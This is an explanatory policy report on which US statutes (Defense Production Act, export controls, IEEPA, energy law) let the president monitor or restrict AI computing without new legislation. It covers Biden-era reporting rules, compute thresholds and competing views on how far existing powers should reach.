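# US executive powers over AI computing: what the president can order without new legislation

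## Background: how a president can act on computing power without Congress

The US president and federal agencies can monitor, restrict or redirect the computing power behind artificial intelligence without a new act of Congress. Most of their authority to do so comes from four bodies of law: the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), and the statutes under which federal regulators oversee the electricity grid. Congress wrote these laws for war production, trade, sanctions and power lines. Some of them plainly apply to a data center full of AI chips, but lawyers disagree about whether others do.

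### Compute and training runs

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train or run AI systems. One can count it in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, or in chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Many of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first developed to draw images on screens. AI researchers began using them in earnest around 2010 to 2012. Companies now install thousands of them in data centers, large buildings that provide power, cooling and fast connections between chips.

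A training run is the single long computation that produces an AI model. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, its weights. During the run the chips pass text, images or other data through the network and adjust the weights a little after each batch, so that the network's predictions improve. The size of the run depends mainly on how many weights there are and how much data the developer feeds in. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text would then take

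6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, could do that in a little under four weeks if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The total is just short of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risks", according to the research group Epoch AI. Lawmakers use such thresholds to roughly identify frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time. Running a finished model for customers also takes compute, which a rule about training alone would not cover.

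Hardware is a practical starting point for regulating AI because a chip sits in one place at a time, while anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a finished model at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues add that large clusters of chips draw enough power to be detectable, that owners can deny users access, that officials can measure and verify quantities of chips, and that a few firms dominate key steps in making them. They argue that a government that controls compute could see who is building what, steer resources toward some uses, and enforce prohibitions.

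Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, while Chinese companies held just over 5%. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic got almost all of their compute from cloud providers. Orders to a few American firms would therefore affect most of the world's supply, and an order to a cloud provider could affect a developer that owns hardly any chips.

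However, Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using roughly 10% to 15%. A rule based only on chip counts would therefore cover a great deal of computing by companies that train nothing near the frontier. Outsiders also know much less about who uses compute than about who owns it. Epoch AI launched its tracker of compute use only in September 2026 (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), and its figures are estimates. An official who wanted the actual numbers would need either the companies' cooperation or a legal power to demand them.

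Sastry and colleagues are cautious about how far governments should go in controlling compute. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, and some specialized models could be dangerous while using very little. Companies may evade controls or relocate. Close monitoring can expose trade secrets and private data, and control over compute concentrates power in whoever holds it. The paper recommends exempting small-scale computing, and its many coauthors disagree about which controls, if any, they would want.

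### From Congress to an agency

An executive order is a written directive signed by the president. It can tell federal officials what to do, but it creates no new power over private companies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a delegation from Congress. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress" or from the Constitution (reproduced by the National Constitution Center). He noted that two statutes, including the Defense Production Act (DPA) as it then stood, allowed a president to take property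 under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them.

President Trump's order of June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", illustrates the limit. Under its framework, developers give the government access to certain frontier models 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Trump invoked no statute, and taking part is voluntary. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) contends that the framework could not lawfully have been compulsory, since courts would quickly have stopped a mandatory permit scheme with no statute behind it. The article suggests that large developers might join anyway, chiefly because a partnership with the White House could protect their lead. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute,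 which takes a free-market position, welcomes the absence of licensing but sees signs of a growing government role.

Where a statute does exist, Congress usually grants power to the president, the president delegates it to the head of a department, and the department issues the regulation or letter that a company receives. For the DPA, the standing delegation is Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012 and which the law firm Covington (2026) likens to an operating manual. The order divides the power to prioritize contracts and allocate materials among departments. The Energy Department covers energy, Health and Human Services covers health resources, and Commerce covers most other industrial materials and services, so chips would ordinarily fall to Commerce and a data center's electricity to Energy.

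Presidents can reassign these powers among departments whenever they like. In March 2026 Trump let the Energy secretary use certain powers over domestic energy supply that Obama's order had placed with Commerce. In September another order let Interior and Energy each use certain energy powers independently, as the local news site Fingerlakes1.com reported in *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

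A president can issue an order very quickly. By custom, the White House budget office circulates a draft and Justice Department lawyers check its legality, but Richards found no legal penalty for skipping those steps. Courts do not directly review the president's actions under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that sets out how agencies must make decisions, but they do review what agencies do to carry out the order. A company that objects will therefore usually sue the agency, and the case depends heavily on which instrument the agency chose.

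A later president can generally revoke an executive order by signing another. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Regulations an agency has issued are more durable because they stay in force until the agency itself withdraws or replaces them.

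### Letters, orders and rules

The least formal instrument is a letter to one company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can send an "is-informed" letter telling the company it now needs a license for a specified export. BIS does not have to publish the letter or ask for comments first. In August 2022, it sent Nvidia a letter requiring a license to ship A100 and H100 chips to China. The requirement took effect immediately, and the public learned of it because Nvidia told its investors.

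An agency order decides a particular matter and binds the parties it names. The agency normally cites its statute, sets out findings and publishes the order, which gives a court something to review. Agencies can still act quickly. In May 2025, days before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Energy secretary ordered it to stay available for operation.

Rules apply to everyone in a class, including companies that the agency has never heard of. An interim final rule is a regulation that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, though the agency still invites them and may revise the rule later. BIS issued one in October 2022, about six weeks after the Nvidia letter, to impose general controls on exports of advanced chips to China. These controls also covered other sellers and later chips with similar performance.

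The most formal of the four instruments is a rule made after notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal with its legal basis, gives the public time to respond (often 30 to 60 days), reads the comments, and publishes a final rule with an explanation. The agency must answer significant objections, or a court may set the rule aside. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. The whole process takes months, and often more than a year for a contested rule. To repeal the rule, the agency must ordinarily repeat this procedure, unless an exemption applies.

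### The four sources of power

Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the president can direct private industry for national defense. Title I lets officials place rated orders, which a supplier must accept and fill ahead of its other customers' orders. Title III lets the government support industry through loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII lets it collect information from industry. To use rated orders, the president need only deem them "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and does not have to declare an emergency. The DPA binds domestic firms, whether or not they sell abroad. Presidents of both parties have used it often, for vaccines and munitions among other things, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported in October that the administration was turning to it for gasoline and diesel. Congress may restrict when rated orders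 can be used. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April would limit Title I priorities to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives the president permanent authority, with no emergency required, over exports of civilian goods, software and technology that have military uses. The Commerce Department exercises this authority through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The controls apply when a controlled item leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another, or reaches a prohibited user or use. They bind exporters as well as foreign companies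 that resell American chips. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Violations carry civil and criminal penalties. ECRA gives the president less power over a company that runs its own chips in the United States with a staff of citizens and permanent residents, because such a company may export nothing.

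The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president powers that are usually delegated to the Treasury for sanctions and have been delegated to Commerce for some technology matters. Before using them, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source lies wholly or substantially abroad. The president may then investigate, regulate or block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. These restrictions bind Americans as well as foreigners, but only in dealings that involve a foreign interest. The president can therefore restrict a cloud provider's rental of chips to an overseas customer much more easily than its rental of the same chips to a purely American one. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

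Congress gave most federal authority over electricity directly to a regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The president appoints its members, of whom there are up to five, with the Senate's consent. Under the Federal Power Act, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, and it can change the terms of such service when it finds them unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. Its orders bind utilities and grid operators, and they affect data centers through the conditions on which they connect to the grid and draw electricity. States regulate most retail sales. The same act gives the Energy secretary a separate emergency power to direct the generation and delivery of electricity during a war or shortage. The order to the Michigan coal plant relied on this power.

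### What officials can compel, how fast, and how reversibly

Three tests apply to each of these powers. The first is what the government can lawfully compel a company to do. Requiring a company to report a training run is a smaller demand than requiring it to give a federal customer priority on its chips, and forbidding the run is a larger demand than either. A statute that clearly supports one of these demands may not support the others.

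Speed is the time between an official's decision and the day a company must comply. An order sent by letter can take effect immediately. The process takes longer if the president must first declare an emergency or the agency must first write rules. It is therefore hard to judge from a statute's existence alone how soon officials could use it on a data center.

How easily a successor can reverse an action depends on whether doing so means signing a new order, withdrawing a letter, or repeating a rulemaking. Reversibility also depends on whether the underlying power lasts. Most of the Defense Production Act (DPA) expires unless Congress renews it, and lately Congress has renewed it for months at a time. A November 2025 law moved the expiry date from September 30, 2025, which had already passed, to January 30, 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2025), and a further extension ran to September 30, 2026.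 The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the August text for the next stopgap funding law, set the expiry date at December 11, 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported the signing of that law in early September. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that on December 3 Congress was still negotiating a year-end package, the kind of bill that has carried the DPA's recent extensions.

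## Three views of how far existing law should be used

Congress can rewrite the DPA each time it renews it, so the debate over these powers covers both what a president may do today and what Congress should change. There are roughly three positions. Some people want officials to use existing powers to oversee AI now. Others accept demands for information and controls at the border, but want a new statute before the government regulates training or release inside the United States. A third group thinks presidents already have too much power and wants Congress to take some of it back. Several of the writers below partly agree with two of these positions.

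### Using existing powers now

The main argument for making broad use of existing law is that frontier models improve within months, while Congress may take years to pass a law about them. In *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and the policy group Governing for Impact urge agencies to be ready to use "every tool at their disposal". The two groups added in *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, published by Tech Policy Press, that the government could do a lot about significant AI risks even if Congress did nothing.

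*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, is the best source for the legal detail. It was written while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was still in force. The institute started from an ambitious goal in which the government would track and license both AI hardware and the creation of frontier models, and license the models' release. It then assessed which of these tasks each existing statute could support, and ranked the statutes by how useful and realistic they looked. The DPA came first, then the export regulations and IEEPA, followed by conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law.

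Existing laws could together make a partial system of oversight. Officials could ask developers for reports under the DPA, license chip exports under the EAR, and use IEEPA to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. Federal contracts would add some leverage. The president sets contracting policy under the Procurement Act, and courts generally uphold conditions that have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. The institute suggests a standard clause that would forbid contractors to publish a sufficiently advanced model until reviewers had found it safe. A developer could avoid the clause by giving up federal business, so the government could also forbid its contractors to deal with companies that ignore the conditions. The institute calls this step novel and aggressive but thinks it would probably hold up in court.

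Some existing powers depend on companies' cooperation. Section 708 of the DPA gives companies that join a voluntary agreement approved by the president a defense against antitrust suits over actions taken to carry it out. Rival developers could share information about dangerous capabilities, or even agree on how fast their training runs should grow, with less fear of prosecution for collusion.

The Biden administration relied on similar reasoning in 2023. Its order used the DPA to require reports from frontier developers, citing the need for "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* quotes that line to attack it. The DPA exists to keep the things that national defense depends on available. If AI is one of them, officials have a reason to ask whether developers can keep their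 models secure and working. For cloud providers, the administration used IEEPA, relying on an existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks that dated from 2015, so Biden did not have to declare a new one.

Defenders of the Trump administration's June 2026 order, which made the developer Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, point to the breadth of export control law. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's case that these controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that they exist to govern civilian products with military uses, such as frontier models. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Someone worried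 about a dangerous model would see this as a merit, because officials can act the same day.

The institute is more cautious than some who might cite its survey. It says that existing law cannot support a complete oversight regime, and that in the vast majority of cases presidents should not create programs this important without Congress. It also deliberately included doubtful authorities and declined to estimate whether any particular use would survive a lawsuit. The survey is therefore good evidence of what an administration might try, but weaker evidence of what a court would allow. The most defensible version of this position treats existing powers as a stopgap until Congress acts.

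### A new statute for training and release

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the strength of the government's legal position depends on what it demands. Biden had used the part of the act that covers gathering information. The Pentagon appeared to be threatening to use the part that lets officials compel companies to act, which Rozenshtein called "an enormous escalation". Even under that part, the government has a strong case when it asks for priority access to a product that a company already sells. The more a demand differs from that, he wrote, the harder it is to defend.

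Rozenshtein thought that neither side was certain to win in a dispute over the Pentagon's most likely demand, and that the statute's broad language arguably favored the government. His objection was mostly about who should decide. Congress had set no substantive rules for military AI, so officials were trying to settle a question about autonomous weapons and surveillance with a law meant for steel mills and tank factories. He also pointed out that officials may not need to win in court, because a credible threat alone can change a company's behavior. If so, a vague statute gives the government more power in practice than a judge would find in it, and a clearer law would protect companies as well as guide officials.

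Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the government to approve frontier models before release, but in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) they find that no agency has the power to require this. Their finding deserves some weight because it runs against the policy they favor.

They begin with the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim powers of vast economic or political importance. They have no doubt that the rule would apply, because private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They find no agency with that permission. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate AI in medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration can regulate it in aircraft, but neither has authority over what a general-purpose model can do. The National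 Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards for AI but cannot enforce them.

Mark and Scher think the DPA does not fill the gap, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies. Advanced chips could be called a scarce material, but a model's weights hardly could, since they are easily copied. On a generous reading, the DPA might let officials order cloud providers to put vetted customers first or to report large training runs, but neither order would necessarily stop a developer from releasing a model. Mark and Scher accept that emergency powers might permit restrictions in a true emergency, but they want a system that acts well before one.

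Nine months later the Commerce Department restricted access to two models anyway, using export control law. According to Loveless, Anthropic complied within hours, so the order took effect without a judge's approval. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. Mark and Scher's conclusion therefore seems more likely to hold for training inside the United States than for release, since a developer that cannot separate foreign users from American ones may have to withdraw a model from everyone.

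The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, accepts that the June 2026 action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The administration would have to disclose each use, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. Two years earlier, under a different administration, the same think tank had urged agencies to use every tool they had, and the June action used one of those tools.

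The obvious objection to a new agency is delay. Mark and Scher themselves say creating one could take years, and ordinary rulemaking would follow. White House review of a significant rule can take up to 90 days before public comment and another 90 after it. With a 60-day comment period, the process could take eight months, not counting drafting. Mark and Scher suggest that Congress exempt the agency from White House review, and they note that rules on military or foreign affairs can skip public comment.

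By mid-2026, a Senate committee was preparing to consider frontier AI legislation, three states had their own laws, and each of the three leading developers had offered a blueprint for a federal law, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. These developments make a federal statute more likely than it was in 2024, but a committee's plans are a poor guide to when one will pass.

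### Narrowing the powers

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, saw Biden's reporting duty as the start of a "backdoor licensing regime". It argues that once officials can demand test results and decide what counts as safe, they become gatekeepers, and companies have to take direction from them under a law meant for wartime. The group also worries that heavy use of the DPA could drive chip factories abroad, because a future president might redirect a US factory's output or limit its sales. That could weaken the industrial base the act is supposed to protect.

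Later events have weakened part of this case. The National Taxpayers Union argued that AI had little provable connection to national defense, and noted that no model had yet won a $5 million prize for matching a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities were serious enough to prompt Trump's June order on frontier AI. The concerns about gatekeeping and investment do not depend on AI being weak, though, and may matter more now that it is powerful.

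*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, makes a more legal version of the argument. Mehra reads the DPA as a law for ensuring that critical goods are available. AI was not in short supply, and much of Biden's order concerned issues like discrimination, fraud and the labeling of AI-generated content. Mehra would require three things of any future order: a concrete connection to national defense capabilities, a specific and identifiable threat, and measures tied to tangible defense needs. The first requirement comes from a 1990s appeals court case about the Procurement Act, in which the judges did not accept general benefits to the government as a sufficient connection.

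Mehra thinks courts applying those tests would probably uphold an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries. An order could also require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks on defense networks. A carefully drafted reporting duty might therefore pass, even though Biden's, on this reading, did not. Mehra also doubts that a new statute would help, because members of Congress know little about AI and would probably give an agency broad discretion. The agency would then depend on the leading companies for information and might write rules that their smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

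Other free-market groups are concerned about the expanding use of the DPA in general. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes a wartime law that has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention", which both parties use to subsidize industries they favor. R Street's *Stop Misusing and Abusing the Defense Production Act* accepts using the act where markets leave a real security problem unsolved, but argues that opportunistic use rewards political connections over productivity.

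J. Benton Heath, a law professor at Temple University, shares the worry about favoritism but not the free-market starting point. Heath argues in Just Security that markets always have rules, and that what matters is whom the rules empower. Under Trump's voluntary framework of June 2026, the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models are covered. Trump's order does not define the "trusted partners" who get early access, or limit how long their head start lasts. The agencies are to design the framework with AI developers, and the order names no other participants. Heath notes that within a day, the law firm A&O Shearman was advising companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of selection.

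The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner had earlier given a hypothetical example of what secrecy could permit, in which an administration gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuses the other. Companies had already acted on informal government requests. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

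In the abstract of a longer paper, which Lawrence Solum posted in *Heath on the Chokepoint State* (2026), Heath says that administrations of both parties have used control over key points in financial and data networks to reward allies and punish adversaries. Heath proposes combining limits on official discretion from within government with places outside its control. Heath also warns that making the current AI process mandatory would only entrench the insiders, which counts against the view that a statute alone would cure favoritism.

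The free-market groups have more specific proposals. The National Taxpayers Union would define the DPA's permitted uses more narrowly and require timely congressional approval for new interpretations. Presidents could still act alone on a small core of defense needs, but newer uses would expire on a deadline or need further action from Congress. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump's Executive Order Marks a Key Step* also calls for a tighter definition of "national defense", and would end DPA declarations automatically unless Congress renewed them. It also proposes regular reviews by Congress and inspectors general, and mandatory reporting to show the public how presidents use the act.

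Either plan would probably make a permanent reporting duty for training runs hard to sustain without Congress. Neither would have prevented the order to Anthropic, because the Commerce Department issued it under export control law. Narrowing the DPA alone would therefore leave the government with the power it has used against a frontier model.

### What the law allows and what is wise

These writers disagree less about the law than their tone suggests. The Institute for Law & AI and Mark and Scher both think a comprehensive licensing regime needs new legislation. Rozenshtein treats the government's right to priority access as settled. Most of the legal dispute over the DPA concerns powers that fall between these two, and reporting requirements are the clearest example. The institute considers the main public objections to Biden's reporting duty legally dubious. Mark and Scher think a generous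 reading of the act might support such a duty but would not rely on it. Mehra thinks Biden's version was unlawful but that a narrower one could be lawful.

A writer's policy preferences also don't reliably predict their legal conclusions. Mark and Scher want strict controls but find no authority for them, while Conner thinks the June order may have been legitimate but still regards the system around it as dangerous. The campaign to narrow the DPA gives some support to people who read it broadly, because if the act clearly excluded AI, a court could say so and Congress would have less need to amend it. Reformers might still reasonably want to spare companies from having to litigate the question.

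The policy disagreement depends on how soon AI could cause serious harm compared with how soon Congress might act, and on how much one trusts officials to use their discretion fairly. Interpreting the statutes won't settle either question. Existing powers seem easier to defend when used to require developers to report their work than when used to require them to get permission for it. A uniform reporting duty gives officials few chances to favor friends, and imposing one by mistake does less harm than wrongly stopping a training run. The National Taxpayers Union would reply that a government file of developers' secrets is a security risk, so the duty would have to be narrow and the file well protected.

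The remaining disputes come down to these questions:

1. Does the DPA's power to collect information cover continuing reports on training runs and data centers, or only information that helps secure defense supplies?
2. Can officials use the DPA to change how a company uses its chips, for example by reserving them for approved customers, when the company sells no such service?
3. How far does export control law follow a chip after its sale, and what can it require of the data center that holds it?
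4. Does a foreign national's use of a model count as an export? Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the June order as stretching rules about transfers of technology to cover mere use.
5. How much of the cloud business can a president regulate under IEEPA, which exempts "informational materials" and may therefore exempt model weights?
6. Can energy regulators demand anything of a data center beyond what the grid needs? The institute's survey does not list them among its authorities.
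7. Will courts apply the major questions doctrine when a president invokes national security? Mehra expects more deference there, while Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow federal path to regulating models whose weights anyone can download.
8. How soon does each power bind a company, and what must a later administration do to undo it?

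## Whether the Defense Production Act can require reports on training runs and data centers

The DPA gives the government good grounds to ask AI companies what they are training and what hardware they own. A one-time survey on those subjects would resemble the surveys the Commerce Department has sent other industries for decades. A requirement to report every quarter for as long as a company works near the frontier is harder to justify. The Biden administration sent a survey in January 2024 and proposed quarterly reports that September. No court ruled on either before President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025.

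### The power to demand information

Section 705 of the act lets the president obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise". Officials can require people to submit reports and keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect books, premises and property. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses this power to survey industry, and its regulations let it question companies, universities, charities and state governments. BIS may excuse a survey recipient that has no physical presence in the United States, has been in business for less than a year, or has no connection with the technology in question. Using a technology counts as a connection, so BIS could question a cloud provider's customers as well as the provider.

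The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to administer or enforce the DPA, and the statute lets the president decide whether it is. In 2003 Congress added that the power "includes" collecting information for studies of how well American industry can support national defense. Before officials request information, someone with the proper authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry. The government must also make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Under the text, the power continues for two years after the act lapses, although a separate provision sets an expiry date for section 705 itself.

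A company that ignores a survey can expect a subpoena, then a court order, and then a contempt ruling if it still refuses. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on chips, but its executives would probably take the threat of prison seriously. BIS does not accept a private confidentiality agreement as a reason to withhold information, and it can return answers that give only totals when it asked for details.

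If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose its answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer. BIS treats all survey answers as confidential, even without a request. These rules do not protect the answers from hackers. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Baker (2021) suggested that Congress or the president set cybersecurity standards for information collected under the act.

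### What companies had to disclose

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. The order cites the Defense Production Act without naming section 705 (Federal Register, 2023). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security later confirmed that it was relying on section 705.

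The developers' duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". These are models with at least tens of billions of weights that work across many subjects and could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Developers had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from physical and cyber attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them
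- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously or fail, and what the company did in response

Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, the last item included any tests the company had run on a few specified dangers, such as a model helping people without state backing make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, or copying itself.

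Owners of large clusters had to report only each cluster's existence, location and computing power. The duty applied whether or not they trained models themselves, so it could cover a cloud company that only rented out its chips.

Biden set temporary reporting thresholds for Commerce to revise. They covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They also covered any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. The 10²⁶ threshold is about eleven times the compute needed to train a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens.

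Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to make disclosures. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the new reporting requirement three days later. The public learned little about the survey's questions, and by the middle of that year the Commerce Department had published no further details, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

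### The quarterly reports BIS proposed

BIS proposed a continuing reporting system in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024, as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would have covered US citizens, permanent residents, US organizations (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to email BIS by January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 about any training run or cluster they planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds.

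BIS would then have sent questions on the subjects in Biden's order. The company would have had 30 days to reply, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify a complete one. A company that stopped doing reportable work would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the reports would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work. This suggests a light burden, though the estimate leaves out the harm a leak could cause. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment from the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) recommended that BIS go further, with broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for AI companies' workers, and a registry to track large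 collections of chips.

The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. Biden's order counted machines connected at more than 100 gigabits per second within a single data center. BIS dropped the single-site condition and raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. A company could no longer have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two neighboring buildings if the link between them was fast enough. However, a cluster with a network speed between 100 and 300 gigabits per second would no longer have qualified.

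BIS also proposed two rules for counting operations, each of which can change a total by a factor of two. Companies would have to ignore "sparsity", a technique that skips some calculations involving zeros and often doubles a chip's advertised speed. They would also have to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, in line with industry practice.

### How big a reportable cluster is

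Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, leaving out sparsity. A cluster of 100,000 therefore reaches the threshold:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁰ operations per second.

Training never runs at this theoretical speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the cluster achieves 40% of it, the time needed to reach the threshold for a model is

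10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days.

Each chip in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which began shipping in 2025, can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on the same basis. Only 40,000 of them would reach the cluster threshold. They would also need 29 days to pass 10²⁶ operations, since the cluster as a whole is no faster. A cluster of 100,000 GB300 chips would need less than 12 days. As hardware improves, a fixed threshold covers smaller groups of chips. Under both Biden's order and the BIS proposal, Commerce was expected to keep updating the threshold.

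Neither document specified the numerical precision at which to count operations. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a company that trained in 8-bit arithmetic might have reached the cluster threshold with 50,000 H100s. A new version of the rule would need to specify the precision.

The model threshold also applies to companies with smaller clusters. A developer with 10,000 H100s would be far below the cluster threshold, but it could pass 10²⁶ operations in a training run of about nine and a half months and would then have to report the run.

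Quarterly reporting is slow compared with these training times. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s decides on April 20 to start a run on May 1. It could finish by the end of May and first notify BIS on July 15. BIS would then send questions and might not get answers until mid-August. The six-month forecast would give officials advance notice of runs that companies plan well ahead, but an agency that wanted to know about every run before it began would also have to require companies to report changes of plan.

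### Whether standing reports count as studying industry

Critics argue that Congress created section 705 to help the government run the DPA and study the industries that supply national defense, so the section does not support permanent reporting on commercial products not made for the military. Mehra accepts that the section's language is broad, but argues that the president's discretion extends only to carrying out the act's purposes. The information Biden demanded seems to Mehra more useful for designing future regulations than for producing or protecting anything the military needs.

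In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) call the part of the act that contains section 705 a "potpourri" of provisions, meant mostly to help administer the rest of the act. They say people usually understand the information power as a way to find weak points in supply chains. Their article only partly supports the objection, because it concerns a plan for the government to vet models before release, which is a bigger demand than a report.

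BIS had answered much of this in its 2024 proposal. It argued that companies that make military vehicles, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need frontier models to keep up with foreign competitors. In its view, the government must therefore be ready to ensure that such models are available, so it needs to know who is developing them and who has the hardware. BIS said the military also needs models that work reliably and that attackers cannot disable. It also argued that tests for dangerous capabilities would help officials judge what adversaries might do with AI and whether to invest in defenses.

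This reasoning is more convincing for some of the required information than for the rest. The location and capacity of a data center are ordinary facts about industrial capacity. Questions about the security of model weights are easy to connect to defense if the military will depend on those models. The connection is less direct for a test of whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a pathogen, although the DPA's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. BIS also wanted the power to request any "other information" about a model's safety or risks to national security. That would probably be the hardest part to defend in court, because it has no obvious limit.

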